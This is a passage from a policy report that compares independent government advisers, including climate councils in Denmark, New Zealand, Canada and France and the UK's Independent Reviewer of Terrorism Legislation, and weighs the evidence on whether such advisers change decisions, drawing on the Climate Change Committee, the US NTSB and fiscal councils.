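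Parliament is probably what makes the Danish duty effective. Danish governments usually need votes from other parties, so a minister who dismisses the council's finding may have to defend that decision to them. The British Parliament has no set procedure for judging ministers' reply to the Climate Change Committee or requiring further measures. If Britain copied only the wording of the Danish Act, a government with a large majority could assess its own policies generously and win any vote on them. A British version would be safer if the adviser's finding triggered the duty directly, as in Germany.

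### New Zealand's retreat

New Zealand copied the British model more closely than most countries did. Its Zero Carbon Act of 2019, which passed with support from both main parties, created a Climate Change Commission to advise on emissions budgets and monitor progress. The Act also made it the commission's job to advise ministers on the direction of each five-year emissions reduction plan before they wrote it, which the British committee does less formally.

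In December 2024 the commission recommended a tougher 2050 target for methane, which comes mostly from farm animals in New Zealand. The New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* instead weakened the target from a cut of 24–47 per cent below 2017 levels to a cut of 14–24 per cent. The government introduced the bill on 8 December 2025, and it passed all its remaining stages in the House the next day.

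The Act then required the commission to revise its advice on emissions budgets by 31 March 2027 to reflect the weaker target. The commission remains independent in a narrow sense, since ministers cannot tell it what the new budgets should be. But it has to work from a target it had advised against, and ministers can then say that their budgets follow expert advice.

A second bill, introduced in July 2026, would change the commission's role. According to the Ministry for the Environment's *About the amendment Bill* (2026), the commission would no longer have to advise ministers before they write an emissions reduction plan. Ministers would have until the end of the calendar year to answer its yearly monitoring report, instead of three months from receiving it. Since the report would arrive in April, they could take about eight months to answer, and the next report would be due four months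 later.

The ministry argues that the changes remove duplication. The commission would still advise on budgets and report every year, and a minister could still ask for its views on a plan. Some of this is fair. Even *Changes announced to the Climate Change Response Act 2002* (2025), a highly critical account by the campaign group Lawyers for Climate Action, accepted that some of the proposals were reasonable. But the commission's advice is a much weaker check if ministers can choose whether to ask for it. The group pointed out that ministers had ignored several of the commission's recommendations on the previous plan, including reform of the emissions trading scheme. Under the bill, they could avoid receiving such recommendations before they write the next plan.

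The commission still has some influence. The July bill also proposed setting the rules of the trading scheme every two years instead of every year. In August, after feedback from the public consultation and the commission, the government said it would keep setting them every year.

It is unclear whether the rest of the bill will take effect, because the commission's future became part of the negotiations to form a government. ACT, a partner in Prime Minister Christopher Luxon's coalition, had revived its policy of abolishing the commission, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACT policy to disestablish Climate Change Commission revived*. The election on 7 November 2026 then left the coalition with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. Outlook India's *One Seat Short Of Power* reported that the Opportunity Party, which won seven seats, made protecting the commission's role a condition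 of its support. Talks began on 29 November, and analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds ‘constructive’ coalition talks with Opportunity’s Wong* (2026) thought they could last into 2027.

### Canada and France

In Canada, members of the climate advisory body resigned before the government changed the law. A 2021 Act gives the Net-Zero Advisory Body its statutory basis and requires the environment minister to respond publicly to its advice. In December 2025, members including its co-chair, the climate scientist Simon Donner, resigned after the federal government made an agreement with Alberta that relaxed several climate rules and supported a new oil pipeline. The duty to respond was of little help because it applies to advice already given and does not require ministers to consult the body before making a deal.

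The French government must reply to the High Council on Climate within six months, but the council's money comes from the Prime Minister's budget. Averchenkova treats the council's dedicated budget line as a safeguard. The budget line keeps the funding visible, but the council still depends financially on the head of the government it assesses. Its members have issued a press release reaffirming their independence.

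### Which features travel

A deadline for the government to reply would work in almost any political system, and New Zealand's three-month limit shows that it can be short. So would Denmark's method of appointment, in which the council selects a candidate for a vacancy and the minister appoints them. This makes it harder for a government to fill the council with allies, although a council that picks its own successors could become narrow in its views.

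Other parts of the model depend on how a country's parliament works. In Britain, most scrutiny of ministers' replies comes from select committees, the permanent groups of MPs that follow each department and question ministers in public. No climate law requires the committees to do this. If a country without active committees copied the British duty to respond, the replies might go unread. Ireland's arrangement, which gives a parliamentary committee a defined part in the process, may be a better model for such a country. It might also suit Britain, since select committees can choose to work on other subjects instead.

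The party system affects how long an adviser lasts. New Zealand's proportional voting makes single-party majorities rarer than in Britain, but it did not stop a coalition from rewriting the methane target in a day. It also gave a party with seven MPs the chance to defend the commission.

The German and Danish duties to act are the most attractive features to copy for an extreme-risk adviser, because they require the government to act when it falls behind. They are also the hardest to transfer, because without a numerical target Parliament would first have to define what counts as falling short, such as hospitals failing the same emergency exercise two years running.

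## Oversight of secret material by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

Advisers get most of their influence from publishing their findings, but some findings about extreme risks would be dangerous to publish. A report naming the hospitals that would lose power within a day of a grid failure would put pressure on ministers but also help a saboteur choose a target. Much of the National Security Risk Assessment therefore stays secret, as would many details of weaknesses in infrastructure or defences against biological attack. The expert groups that the UK government offered in January 2025 would face the same difficulty.

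The closest British precedent is the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who reads secret papers about the use of terrorism powers and reports to Parliament. David Anderson, a barrister who held the post from 2011 to 2017, described three ingredients of this kind of review in *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (2014): independence from government, unrestricted access to classified documents and security staff, and prompt publication. He knew of only two governments that accepted review on those terms. Ministers who accept them can no longer dismiss the reviewer's criticism by hinting at intelligence the reviewer hasn't seen.

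### Law and convention

Yearly reviews began in 1984, when Parliament still had to renew the terrorism laws every year. According to the University of Birmingham's *The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2018), the reviews had no statutory basis until the Terrorism Act 2000. The main duties now come from *Terrorism Act 2006, Section 36* (2006), which leaves much to convention. The table compares the section with what happens in practice.

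| | What section 36 requires | What happens by convention |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A yearly report on the Terrorism Act 2000 | Reviewers usually cover the Terrorism Act 2006 as well |
| Access to secrets | Nothing | Departments, police and the intelligence agencies provide what the Reviewer asks for |
| Publication | The Home Secretary must lay the report before Parliament once satisfied that this will not prejudice criminal proceedings | Officials first check the report for security |
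| Redaction | No rules | Reviewers put secret material in separate letters |
| Government's reply | Nothing | The Home Secretary replies in a published document |

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation works part-time at a daily rate and has a room in the Home Office for reading secret material, according to the Reviewer's website. The Reviewer has a high level of security clearance and an academic special adviser, but no staff.

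In 2012 Anderson had no legal right to see the secret material he needed, so he relied on the government to show it to him. The government wanted judges to be able to hear secret evidence in some civil cases, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked him whether any case needed this. Officials' first briefings contained too little detail for him to say. He told the committee that officials might be overcautious or might lack the evidence. The government then gave him unrestricted access to seven cases, and he concluded that the procedure should be available for a small number of claims.

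The threat of a public complaint had worked, but ministers also needed Parliament to approve their proposals. A department with an embarrassing stockpile and no bill to pass would have less reason to show a reviewer its files. In 2014 Anderson asked the government to consider legislating on the Reviewer's access to secret material, the removal of sensitive material from reports and a deadline for publishing them. Parliament widened the Reviewer's remit the following year, but section 36 still gives the Reviewer no right of access.

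Government replies have also varied in speed. In Anderson's first term, the Treasury answered within weeks, but the Home Office took about nine months to send a nine-page reply to his 140-page report of June 2012.

### Two reviews of surveillance powers

In July 2014 ministers rushed a law through Parliament so that phone and internet companies would keep records of their customers' communications. The EU's highest court had just struck down the previous rules. The Liberal Democrats, who were in the governing coalition, and the Labour opposition used their leverage to require that the law expire at the end of 2016 and that Anderson review investigatory powers as a whole.

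*Shades of Independent Review* (Anderson, 2017) is an insider's account that Anderson does not claim is impartial. For his report *A Question of Trust*, he put together a small part-time team with no serving civil servants. It included a retired security official and a human rights barrister, who often argued with each other. He delivered the report on 6 May 2015, the day before a general election, so that nobody could accuse him of writing it to suit the winner.

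The report recommended replacing the existing laws with a single new one, having judges authorise warrants, and creating a powerful oversight body. It made 125 recommendations, one of them in a private letter to the Prime Minister. Parliament enacted the overwhelming majority, with some changes, in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Ministers kept a role in approving warrants alongside the judges. They also gained a new power to make companies keep records of customers' internet connections. Anderson had found the evidence for this power inadequate, but the government later gave parliamentary committees a stronger case.

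While the bill was still in the House of Commons, Labour pressed for another review, this time of four "bulk powers", which let the intelligence agencies collect data in large quantities, including data about people they do not suspect of anything. Anderson had three months to decide whether the powers were useful and whether other methods could achieve the same results. Under the terms of reference, which Anderson reproduced in his report, he was to have all necessary information and access.

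His team consisted of a barrister used to questioning intelligence officers, a technical expert and a former director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. Working with him, they did the following:

1. They agreed with the agencies on a framework for judging results.
2. They questioned 85 officials, who presented 60 case studies.
3. They checked the officials' accounts against intelligence reports written at the time.
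4. They looked at how often the agencies used each power, at cases with negative outcomes and at possible alternatives.
5. They put objections from campaigners and outside technical experts to the agencies.

The team found a proven case for three of the powers and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for the fourth, large-scale interference with computers and other equipment. The published report summarised all 60 case studies. Parliament kept the powers and adopted the review's only recommendation, a panel of technical experts to advise on changing technology.

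Anderson thought Parliament should decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion into people's privacy, so he did not consider that question. A preparedness adviser could similarly check in secret whether an emergency plan would work, publish the conclusion and let Parliament decide how much risk to accept.

Both reviews came at an unusually good time politically, though. Anderson thinks the Reviewer has most influence when powerful people disagree and need someone to arbitrate. Ministers rarely need an arbiter when a risk is being neglected and nobody is arguing about it.

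Anderson had also influenced policy without publishing his evidence. In September 2014 the coalition could not agree whether to let the Home Secretary move terrorism suspects away from their home areas. Anderson reported within six days and recommended restoring the power with limits. The government accepted all ten of his recommendations, although it only partly implemented one or two. He later published the recommendations, but the Home Office would not release even a redacted version of the report. Section 36 did not apply because ministers had commissioned the report separately. Parliament largely accepted his judgement, but without the report, people outside government could not check whether the evidence supported it.

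### Jonathan Hall's recommendations

Jonathan Hall, another barrister, became Reviewer in May 2019. In December 2024 the Home Secretary asked him whether terrorism powers could be adapted for use against hostile states. The question was pressing because MPs wanted the government to ban Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Hall concluded that terrorism law was unsuitable for state bodies and recommended a separate scheme. The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 created one that July (Iran International, 2026). Hall attributed the Act less to his review than to the number of alleged Iranian plots the intelligence services had disrupted, so the review probably influenced the form of the law more than the decision to legislate.

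His yearly reports get a more mixed response. His report on 2023 reached Parliament on 15 July 2025, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Reports* page. About five months later, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, accepted seven of his ten recommendations, partly accepted two and refused one (*Response to the 2023 annual report*, Mahmood, 2025).

The refusal concerned orders that restrict terrorism suspects whom the state cannot prosecute or deport. Hall wanted the government to issue no new orders until the suspect's legal aid was confirmed. Mahmood answered that the orders had to "remain responsive to operational needs", and offered an internal review of past legal aid decisions instead. A year earlier, in *Response to the 2022 annual report* (Cooper, 2024), her predecessor, Yvette Cooper, had rejected his advice to abolish a power to stop travellers near the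 Irish border, arguing that the police needed the strongest possible powers at every international border.

These are proper explanations, even though the law doesn't require any. The letters also report on recommendations from earlier years, and a statute for an extreme-risk adviser should require this too. An accepted recommendation can take years to become law. In November 2024, Cooper was still waiting for a suitable bill to carry out a recommendation from Hall's report on 2018.

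### Australia's monitor

Australia has a similar post, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, with much stronger legal powers. In *To review or monitor terror laws*, published in Counsel, Hall contrasted the single section of law that provides for his own post with the whole statute that Australia passed in 2010. The Monitor can summon witnesses and demand documents, and anyone who refuses faces up to six months in prison.

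These powers did not make ministers publish quickly or reply. According to Anderson, the Monitor submitted a report in December 2012, and the Prime Minister released it the following May, on the day of the federal budget. In November 2013 the Monitor complained of "no apparent response" to any of his 21 recommendations from the previous year. This evidence covers only the Monitor's early years, and later governments may have done better. But at that time British ministers were replying by convention, while Australian ministers ignored a reviewer with much stronger powers. A preparedness adviser would therefore need both a right of access and a duty on government to respond.

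### From laws to plans and stockpiles

The Reviewer's main purpose, according to the explanatory notes to the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* (2015), is to ensure that terrorism laws and their use are "fair, effective and proportionate". A barrister is well qualified to judge that. An adviser on extreme risks would have to decide whether a vaccine factory could increase production in time, or whether engineers could restart the electricity grid after a total failure, and no single person has the expertise for both.

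The Reviewer also learns from cases, because police make arrests and stop travellers every week, whereas emergency plans can go unused for decades. When Anderson reviewed a power to remove people's citizenship, ministers had not used it during the year under review, so he could do little more than describe the likely difficulties. A preparedness adviser would therefore need to observe exercises, inspect stores and test equipment, as well as read files.

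Even the Reviewer's narrower job has been too much work for one part-time lawyer. Anderson's large commissions delayed his other work, so by early 2018 nobody had reported on some of the powers for almost three years. In 2015 the government gave him an extra £50,000 a year for assistance, after deciding not to set up a board to work under him.

Clive Walker, the law professor who advised Anderson, had long wanted a panel of reviewers. Anderson objected that strong candidates might not want to join one, and that its reports could become "the bland products of compromise". This is a reasonable argument for keeping a single Reviewer of terrorism law, but extreme risks cover so many fields that a panel seems unavoidable. One full-time chair could still speak for the panel.

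A better precedent for judging capabilities came after Anderson left the post. After four terrorist attacks in 2017, MI5, the domestic security service, and counter-terrorism police reviewed how they had handled intelligence about the attackers. Anderson checked their work from inside both organisations, reading drafts, demanding proof of claims and pressing for improvements. The nine secret reviews ran to 1,150 pages and made 126 recommendations. He published an unclassified report and sent a classified letter to the Prime Minister and others. The Home Secretary then asked him to report on whether the organisations carried out the changes.

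Anderson thought this worked because the attacks had made the agencies open to change, and because they were more committed to recommendations they had written themselves. He warned that at other times an organisation might treat the process as a formality. That is a serious limitation for extreme risks, since the adviser is meant to find weaknesses before a disaster.

### Closed annexes and cleared readers

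An extreme-risk adviser could publish its main judgements and put the dangerous details in a closed annex. The table shows how this might work.

| Subject | Public report | Closed annex |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | How long supplies of protective equipment would last | Security weaknesses at particular warehouses |
| Blackout | The share of hospitals that passed a test of their backup power | The names of those that failed, and why |
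| Biological attack | Whether the response plan has money and staff, and the date of its last full exercise | The germs or toxins that the country could not detect or treat |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for deliberate attacks, because attackers can exploit published weaknesses. Most findings about natural hazards, such as viruses and solar storms, could be public. Some would also interest a saboteur, such as a finding that a shortage of spare transformers would prolong a blackout after a solar storm.

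Ministers could use the annex to hide material that is merely embarrassing. A statute could limit this by letting them remove material only on listed security grounds. They would have to mark each gap and publish at least a general reason for it, such as "identifies a vulnerable site". The adviser could then state publicly whether it agreed. A deadline for laying the report before Parliament would prevent a security check from delaying it indefinitely.

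Someone outside government must also read the annex. In 2012 the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that it was "wholly dependent" on Anderson to test some of the government's claims, because its members could not see the intelligence. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can read classified material, but in 2014 its oversight covered only the intelligence agencies. Parliament could extend that committee's remit to preparedness or create another committee with security clearance.

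That committee should receive the unredacted report and the minister's reply to the annex, which should have the same deadline as the public reply. Its members could not reveal what they had read, but they could tell Parliament that a reply was late or inadequate. This would be weaker than public criticism, because voters and journalists could not judge the dispute for themselves.

### Capture by the agencies

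A reviewer who depends on the goodwill of security officials may start to share their views. The Home Office pays the Reviewer and provides the Reviewer's room, and the government decides whether to reappoint them. In November 2024, *Terrorism legislation ‘inadequate’ for those travelling abroad, says Independent Reviewer* (Jacques, 2024) reported that Hall had been given another 18 months in the job.

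Hall said he was leaving in 2026 because he thought he had become "arrogant" after repeated requests for advice on security, in which he often took a pessimistic view, according to Jewish News' *Sally Rooney ‘chose to censor herself,’ says outgoing government anti-terror advisor*. This doesn't prove that the agencies had captured him. He had supported the government's ban on the protest group Palestine Action, but in his report that April he warned that terrorism law risked drawing in protesters who intended no harm to people, according to Reuters' *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech* (2026). LBC's *New terror laws watchdog vows to pay attention to ‘liberty and security’* named his successor as Rupert Jones, a former judge.

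Even an honest reviewer can shield the government from scrutiny. In 2011 a High Court judge refused to hear a challenge to the police power to question travellers without suspicion. He noted that Anderson's predecessor, Lord Carlile, had confirmed in his reports that the power was needed. Anderson then called for a review of 14 aspects of the same power, and by 2016 Parliament, the courts and the government had together changed 13 of them. If an adviser wrongly approved a secret pandemic plan, the mistake might go unnoticed until a pandemic began.

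Anderson thought an outside career was the surest protection against pressure, because a barrister can return to other clients. Specialists in biological defence or electricity grids may have fewer alternatives, since they often work for the government or for the companies the adviser would examine. A panel could include members from several professions, appointed for single terms and each free to publish a dissent.

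## Evidence on whether advisers change decisions

An adviser can have four kinds of effect: politicians can cite its work, ministers can change a decision because of it, the changed decision can improve outcomes, and ministers can drop a bad proposal before it becomes public. Researchers have found citations much easier to study than the other effects, because politicians make speeches in public but usually don't disclose the proposals they abandon.

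| Effect | How to look for it | What could mislead a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Count mentions in parliamentary debates | Politicians quote whatever supports a view they already hold |
| Changed decision | Compare recommendations with replies and later action | Ministers may have intended to act anyway |
| Changed outcome | Compare deficits, emissions or deaths with and without an adviser | Countries with advisers differ in other ways |
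| Deterrence | Compare early drafts with what ministers announce | The drafts are normally secret |

### The counterfactual problem

An adviser's effect is the difference between what a government did and what it would have done without the adviser. Researchers have to estimate this counterfactual because nobody can observe it.

A government that creates a climate adviser probably wants to cut emissions already. A crisis can also lead to both an adviser and better policy. Fiscal councils multiplied after the global financial crisis of 2008–9, until there were about 40, according to VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research. Many governments would probably have tried to borrow less in those years whatever advice they received.

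An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose governments with a fiscal council overestimate their budget balance by 0.4 per cent of GDP on average, and governments without one overestimate it by 1.0 per cent. Councils appear to reduce the error by 0.6 points. But suppose the average error was 0.6 per cent in the first group before it had councils, and 1.1 per cent in the second group at that time. Errors then fell by 0.2 points with a council and 0.1 points without, so the estimated effect is only 0.1 points. Even that assumes both groups' errors would have fallen by the same amount without councils.

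Acceptance rates also depend on what advisers choose to recommend. An adviser that wants ten measures might recommend only the two it thinks have a chance of being accepted and, if both are, report an acceptance rate of 100%. The National Infrastructure Commission's high acceptance rate may partly reflect this kind of caution.

### Citations in Parliament

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) covers every mention of the Climate Change Committee in UK parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used the committee's analysis, and its influence on debates grew over the decade. Members cited it on carbon budgets, which it advises on by law, and also on energy policy and spending on flood defences.

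Averchenkova and colleagues also tested whether ministers use an adviser to justify what they have already decided, and found little evidence of this. Politicians mostly used the committee as a source of trusted information, often to hold the government to account or to argue for more ambitious policy. The committee also sometimes promoted policy ideas of its own.

This is good evidence that the committee gave Parliament material it wanted to use, but weak evidence that the committee changed decisions, because an opposition MP can quote it often and still lose the vote. The count also ends in 2018, before the Conservative leadership turned against the Climate Change Act. Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, extend the work to 2019–2025, covering more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions. That period includes Brexit, Covid-19 and growing polarisation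 over climate policy, so it is a harder test of whether all sides still trust the same adviser.

### How ministers answered 592 recommendations

The committee made 700 recommendations in its yearly progress reports between 2009 and 2020. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, compared them with the government's written replies and classified each reply as accepting, rejecting or non-committal. They found replies to 592 recommendations, of which ministers accepted 23 per cent. If the 108 without a reply count as not accepted, the share falls to about 19 per cent.

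CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025), a briefing on the same research, separates advice on mitigation (cutting emissions) from advice on adaptation. The acceptance figures below are the total minus the other two groups.

| | Mitigation, 2009–2020 | Adaptation, 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations with a reply | 484 | 108 |
| Accepted | 22% | 27% |
| Non-committal reply | 31% | 24% |
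| Rejected | 47% | 49% |

Very few recommendations were accepted in full. The briefing puts the figure at 2 per cent of accepted recommendations, which would be about three. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* can be read as putting it at 2 per cent of all recommendations, or about twelve.

These results look very different from the government's own count. In October 2023 ministers claimed to be "partly or fully acting" on 85 per cent of the committee's priority recommendations, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC’s recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. The two figures cover different years and different sets of recommendations, so they do not directly contradict each other. But both edie and ICE noted that ministers were mainly relying on commitments they had already made. Ministers can count a wind farm they were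 going to build anyway as acting on advice, and the adviser can count it as a success, even though the advice did not change the decision.

Written acceptance can overstate or understate advisers' influence. Dudley and colleagues call it a "proxy" for influence and did not study whether the government carried out the recommendations it accepted. Ministers can also give a vague reply and act later, as they did over low-carbon heating in new homes.

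The researchers then used regression analysis to see which kinds of recommendation did best. Ministers were more than four times as likely to accept mitigation advice that covered several sectors as advice about a single sector. Advice on buildings did worse, as did advice that included a numerical target or a deadline. Ministers were more likely to reject mitigation advice addressed to a department without legal responsibility for climate change. On adaptation, they were nearly five times as likely to accept a repeated recommendation as a new one, and less likely to reject advice that fitted their existing policies.

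CAST concludes that advisers should be tenacious. That may be right, but repetition might not be what persuaded ministers. The committee may have repeated the recommendations it thought were gaining support, or the government may have been moving towards them for other reasons. The finding on targets is more awkward, because an adviser could probably raise its acceptance rate by leaving out numbers and dates, which would make its advice much harder to enforce.

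There is fairly good evidence that the committee didn't ask only for what ministers already wanted. *Advising national climate policy makers*, a study of the same 700 recommendations by Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni, found that the committee became more willing to challenge existing policy and referred more often to specific targets. The government also rejected nearly half of the recommendations, which can be a sign that an adviser is doing its job.

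### The safety board that checks what happened next

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a much longer record. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious railway, road, pipeline and marine accidents. It recommends ways to prevent similar accidents but cannot require anyone to adopt them. Since 1967 it has issued more than 15,700 recommendations to about 2,470 regulators, companies, states and other bodies.

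The Board's records are better evidence than the British replies because they cover what recipients did as well as what they promised. Staff read each recipient's response, and Board members vote on whether it is acceptable. A recommendation stays open until the recipient has carried it out or taken a satisfactory alternative, or until the Board gives up on it.

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) says that recipients have implemented 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations the agency has closed, or about 10,700. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) applies the same percentage to all 15,682 recommendations issued by then, which would be about 12,900. The difference is large enough that anyone quoting the rate should say which total it refers to.

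The overall rate is also slow to reflect changes in how recipients respond. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported a success rate of almost 82 per cent when the Board had issued about 12,100 recommendations. If recipients had refused half of the most recent 1,000, the rate would have fallen by only about two points.

In 2025 the Board closed 125 recommendations and judged the response acceptable for 113 of them, or 90 per cent. But 77 of the 113 were addressed to companies, states and others outside the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to those two bodies were still open with responses the Board considered unacceptable.

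| Federal recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulator | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Railway regulator | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Road vehicle safety regulator | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All, including those not listed | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The railway regulator had a perfect score on the recommendations closed that year, but counting only closed cases leaves out the disputes that matter most. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), journalists at the University of Maryland's Howard Center, found that the regulator had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations the Board sent it from 2015 to 2024. That rate, 6 per cent, was the lowest of any regulator in the department. Some of the other recommendations were recent and may still be implemented. The regulator told the journalists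 that it was acting or planning to act on more than 70 per cent of its 102 open recommendations.

Any such rate also gives easy and difficult recommendations equal weight. After a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, a county agency revised its emergency plan, and the Board recorded the response as acceptable. But some recommendations take decades to carry out. In 1970 the Board first asked the regulator to study automatic train control, which stops a train that is speeding or about to pass a red signal. Railways finished installing it on the required lines in 2020. The Board counted 154 accidents in the meantime that the system could have prevented, with more than 300 deaths.

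The history of positive train control shows why it is hard to credit an adviser even when lawmakers follow its advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended the system for decades. In October 2007, after several fatal crashes, the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring it. The bill became law a year later, a month after a train driver who was texting missed a signal at Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. That crash probably did more than the Board's advice to get the law passed. Congress later delayed the requirement at the industry's request, and in 2017 a derailment that the system could have prevented killed three people.

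Transport investigators have an advantage over other researchers because they can sometimes work out what would have happened if a regulator had followed earlier advice. In the 1980s the Board asked for a limit on rail wear, but the regulator never set one. Worn track contributed to a derailment that killed three passengers at Joplin, Montana, in 2021, and investigators found that the limit would have forced the railway to replace that rail. The Board repeated its advice in July 2023. The regulator replied within a month that it "welcomes and will consider all recommendations", and the Board's website showed nothing further by December 2025.

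GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) found that the aviation regulator usually agreed with safety recommendations but was slow to carry them out. The law required it to send the National Transportation Safety Board a first reply within 90 days, but it had set no completion date for most of the Board's recommendations in the review. The regulator had acted or begun to act on 17 of the 18 recommendations that GAO examined in detail, so slow follow-up did not always mean refusal.

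The speed of the government's response seems to depend on how immediate the danger is. In March 2025, less than six weeks after a helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington and killed 67 people, the Board issued two urgent recommendations on helicopter routes. The Transportation Secretary acted immediately, according to the Board. The Board's final report, in January 2026, made 50 more recommendations. The Air Current described some of the aviation regulator's replies, published that May, as vague, and reported that the regulator had promised updates on all of them by the end of May 2027. In July the Board's chairwoman was still pressing for action, insisting that all 50 were necessary to prevent another such collision (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

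An acceptance rate for formal recommendations also leaves out some of the Board's influence. In 2025 the Board recorded 356 "safety actions", improvements that followed its work without a formal recommendation. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit on the approach from 15 to 5 miles an hour. An operator would probably have made some changes after a crash anyway, so the total overstates the Board's effect.

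### Fiscal councils and optimistic forecasts

Fiscal councils offer the best opportunity to compare governments with and without an adviser. Governments publish budget forecasts every year, and economists can soon check them against the results to measure how optimistic the forecasts were. Many countries also have numerical limits on deficits or debt, so economists can see whether governments comply.

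In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) used the 2016 update of the International Monetary Fund's database of councils. They found that countries with a council tended to produce more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and to comply better with their fiscal rules. They call this evidence "tentative" because many councils were new and councils varied widely.

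The result may overstate the councils' effect, because a country with honest officials and a cautious finance ministry may be more likely both to create a council and to forecast accurately. European Union law reduces this problem somewhat, because it required most member states to give monitoring tasks to independent bodies, including some states whose governments might not have chosen to. But governments could still decide how much staff and money the new bodies got, so reluctant ones may have created weak councils.

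Some of the improvement may also be almost automatic. Where a council writes the official forecast, as the OBR does in Britain, the government has replaced a forecaster who had a reason to be optimistic with one who did not. This is a real benefit, but it comes from moving a task out of government and does not show that ministers listen to criticism of work they still do themselves. An extreme-risk adviser might bring a similar benefit if it assessed whether an emergency plan would work, instead of leaving that to the responsible department.

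Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun have also modelled how fiscal councils affect politicians, in work summarised on VoxEU. In their model, short-sighted politicians borrow too much because voters cannot see how competent a government is. A council's public analysis can help voters judge the government's performance, which makes excess borrowing less rewarding for politicians. Voters know even less about a government's pandemic plans than about its budget, so the same reasoning could apply to disasters, but only if voters pay attention to the analysis.

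### Interviews and abandoned proposals

Interviews can provide evidence about decisions that leave no public trace. The World Resources Institute (WRI 2022) compared nine climate advisory bodies in Finland, India, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the United Kingdom through semi-structured interviews that asked experts about perceived impact. People who work with an adviser know how ministers use its advice, but many also have a reason to believe that their work matters.

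Interviews about Britain's Climate Change Act also make it hard to isolate the committee's effect, because the Act created the long-term target, the carbon budgets and the committee together. An expert who credits the Act with changing policy may be describing the effect of a legal target. The researchers who counted parliamentary mentions also wrote a report on the committee in 2018, and Research Professional News (2018) quoted their view that it succeeded because of rigorous analysis and extensive work with outside groups and Parliament. This is a plausible account of how the committee gained influence, but it doesn't measure how much it gained.

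Specialists sometimes conclude that an adviser achieved little. ScienceBrief's research review *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* cites a 2021 comparison of Britain and Denmark. The comparison concluded that the Danish council had little influence on policy, since Danish governments had secured lasting climate commitments through agreements between parties.

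Deterrence is the hardest effect to study, and an adviser that deters many bad proposals can look ineffective. Suppose ministers consider ten bad proposals, drop eight because they expect the adviser to criticise them, and announce the other two despite its objections. The public record would show two defeats for the adviser and no victories, even though it prevented eight of the ten proposals.

The social security regulations that British ministers withdrew are slight evidence of deterrence, but the mini-budget of 2022 suggests that the prospect of criticism can also lead ministers to avoid an adviser. A researcher with access to several years of draft Budgets could compare them with the final versions to see what ministers changed after receiving the OBR's figures. This comparison would still miss ideas that officials never wrote down because they knew what the OBR would conclude.

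### Ranking the evidence

This table ranks the evidence by how well it supports the claim that advisers change what governments and others do. The order would be different for another claim. For example, the parliamentary study is the best evidence that politicians use an adviser's work.

| Rank | Evidence | Why it ranks here | How often the events occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fiscal councils, forecasts and rules | Compares countries with and without councils, but cannot fully separate cause from effect | Every year, in dozens of countries |
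| 2 | NTSB follow-up | Checks action over almost 60 years, but has no comparison group | Accidents happen every week |
| 3 | Replies to the Climate Change Committee | Covers hundreds of recommendations, but only what ministers wrote | Every year |
| 4 | Mentions in Parliament | Complete count, but of speeches | Continual |
| 5 | Interviews | Can reveal private decisions, but rely on memory and opinion | Varies |

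All the quantitative evidence comes from fields where results appear regularly. A finance minister learns within a year or two whether a forecast was wrong. The NTSB usually makes recommendations after a visible accident, often with victims whose families want action. There is no such feedback or pressure to act before a pandemic or national blackout has happened.

Outcomes would also be weak evidence of an adviser's value. Suppose an adviser persuaded a government to take precautions that halved the chance of a disastrous blackout from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The chance of twenty years without a blackout would rise from about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰) to about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). Twenty years without one would be the most likely result with or without the adviser, so it would be very little evidence that the adviser had helped, and one blackout in that time would not prove that the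 adviser had failed.

Researchers could still check whether a preparedness adviser's recommendations led to more spare transformers or better-tested hospital generators. Like the NTSB, they could establish whether the government had acted long before they knew whether the action saved anyone. The history of train control gives some reason to worry about how long governments might take to act. Congress required the system only after repeated fatal crashes, but an extreme-risk adviser would need to persuade ministers before the first disaster.

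## Democratic objections and political backlash

If advisers change what governments decide, voters can reasonably ask why unelected people should have that influence. Critics of the OBR and the Climate Change Committee make four main complaints, all of which could be right even if the advice is good.

### What voters can choose

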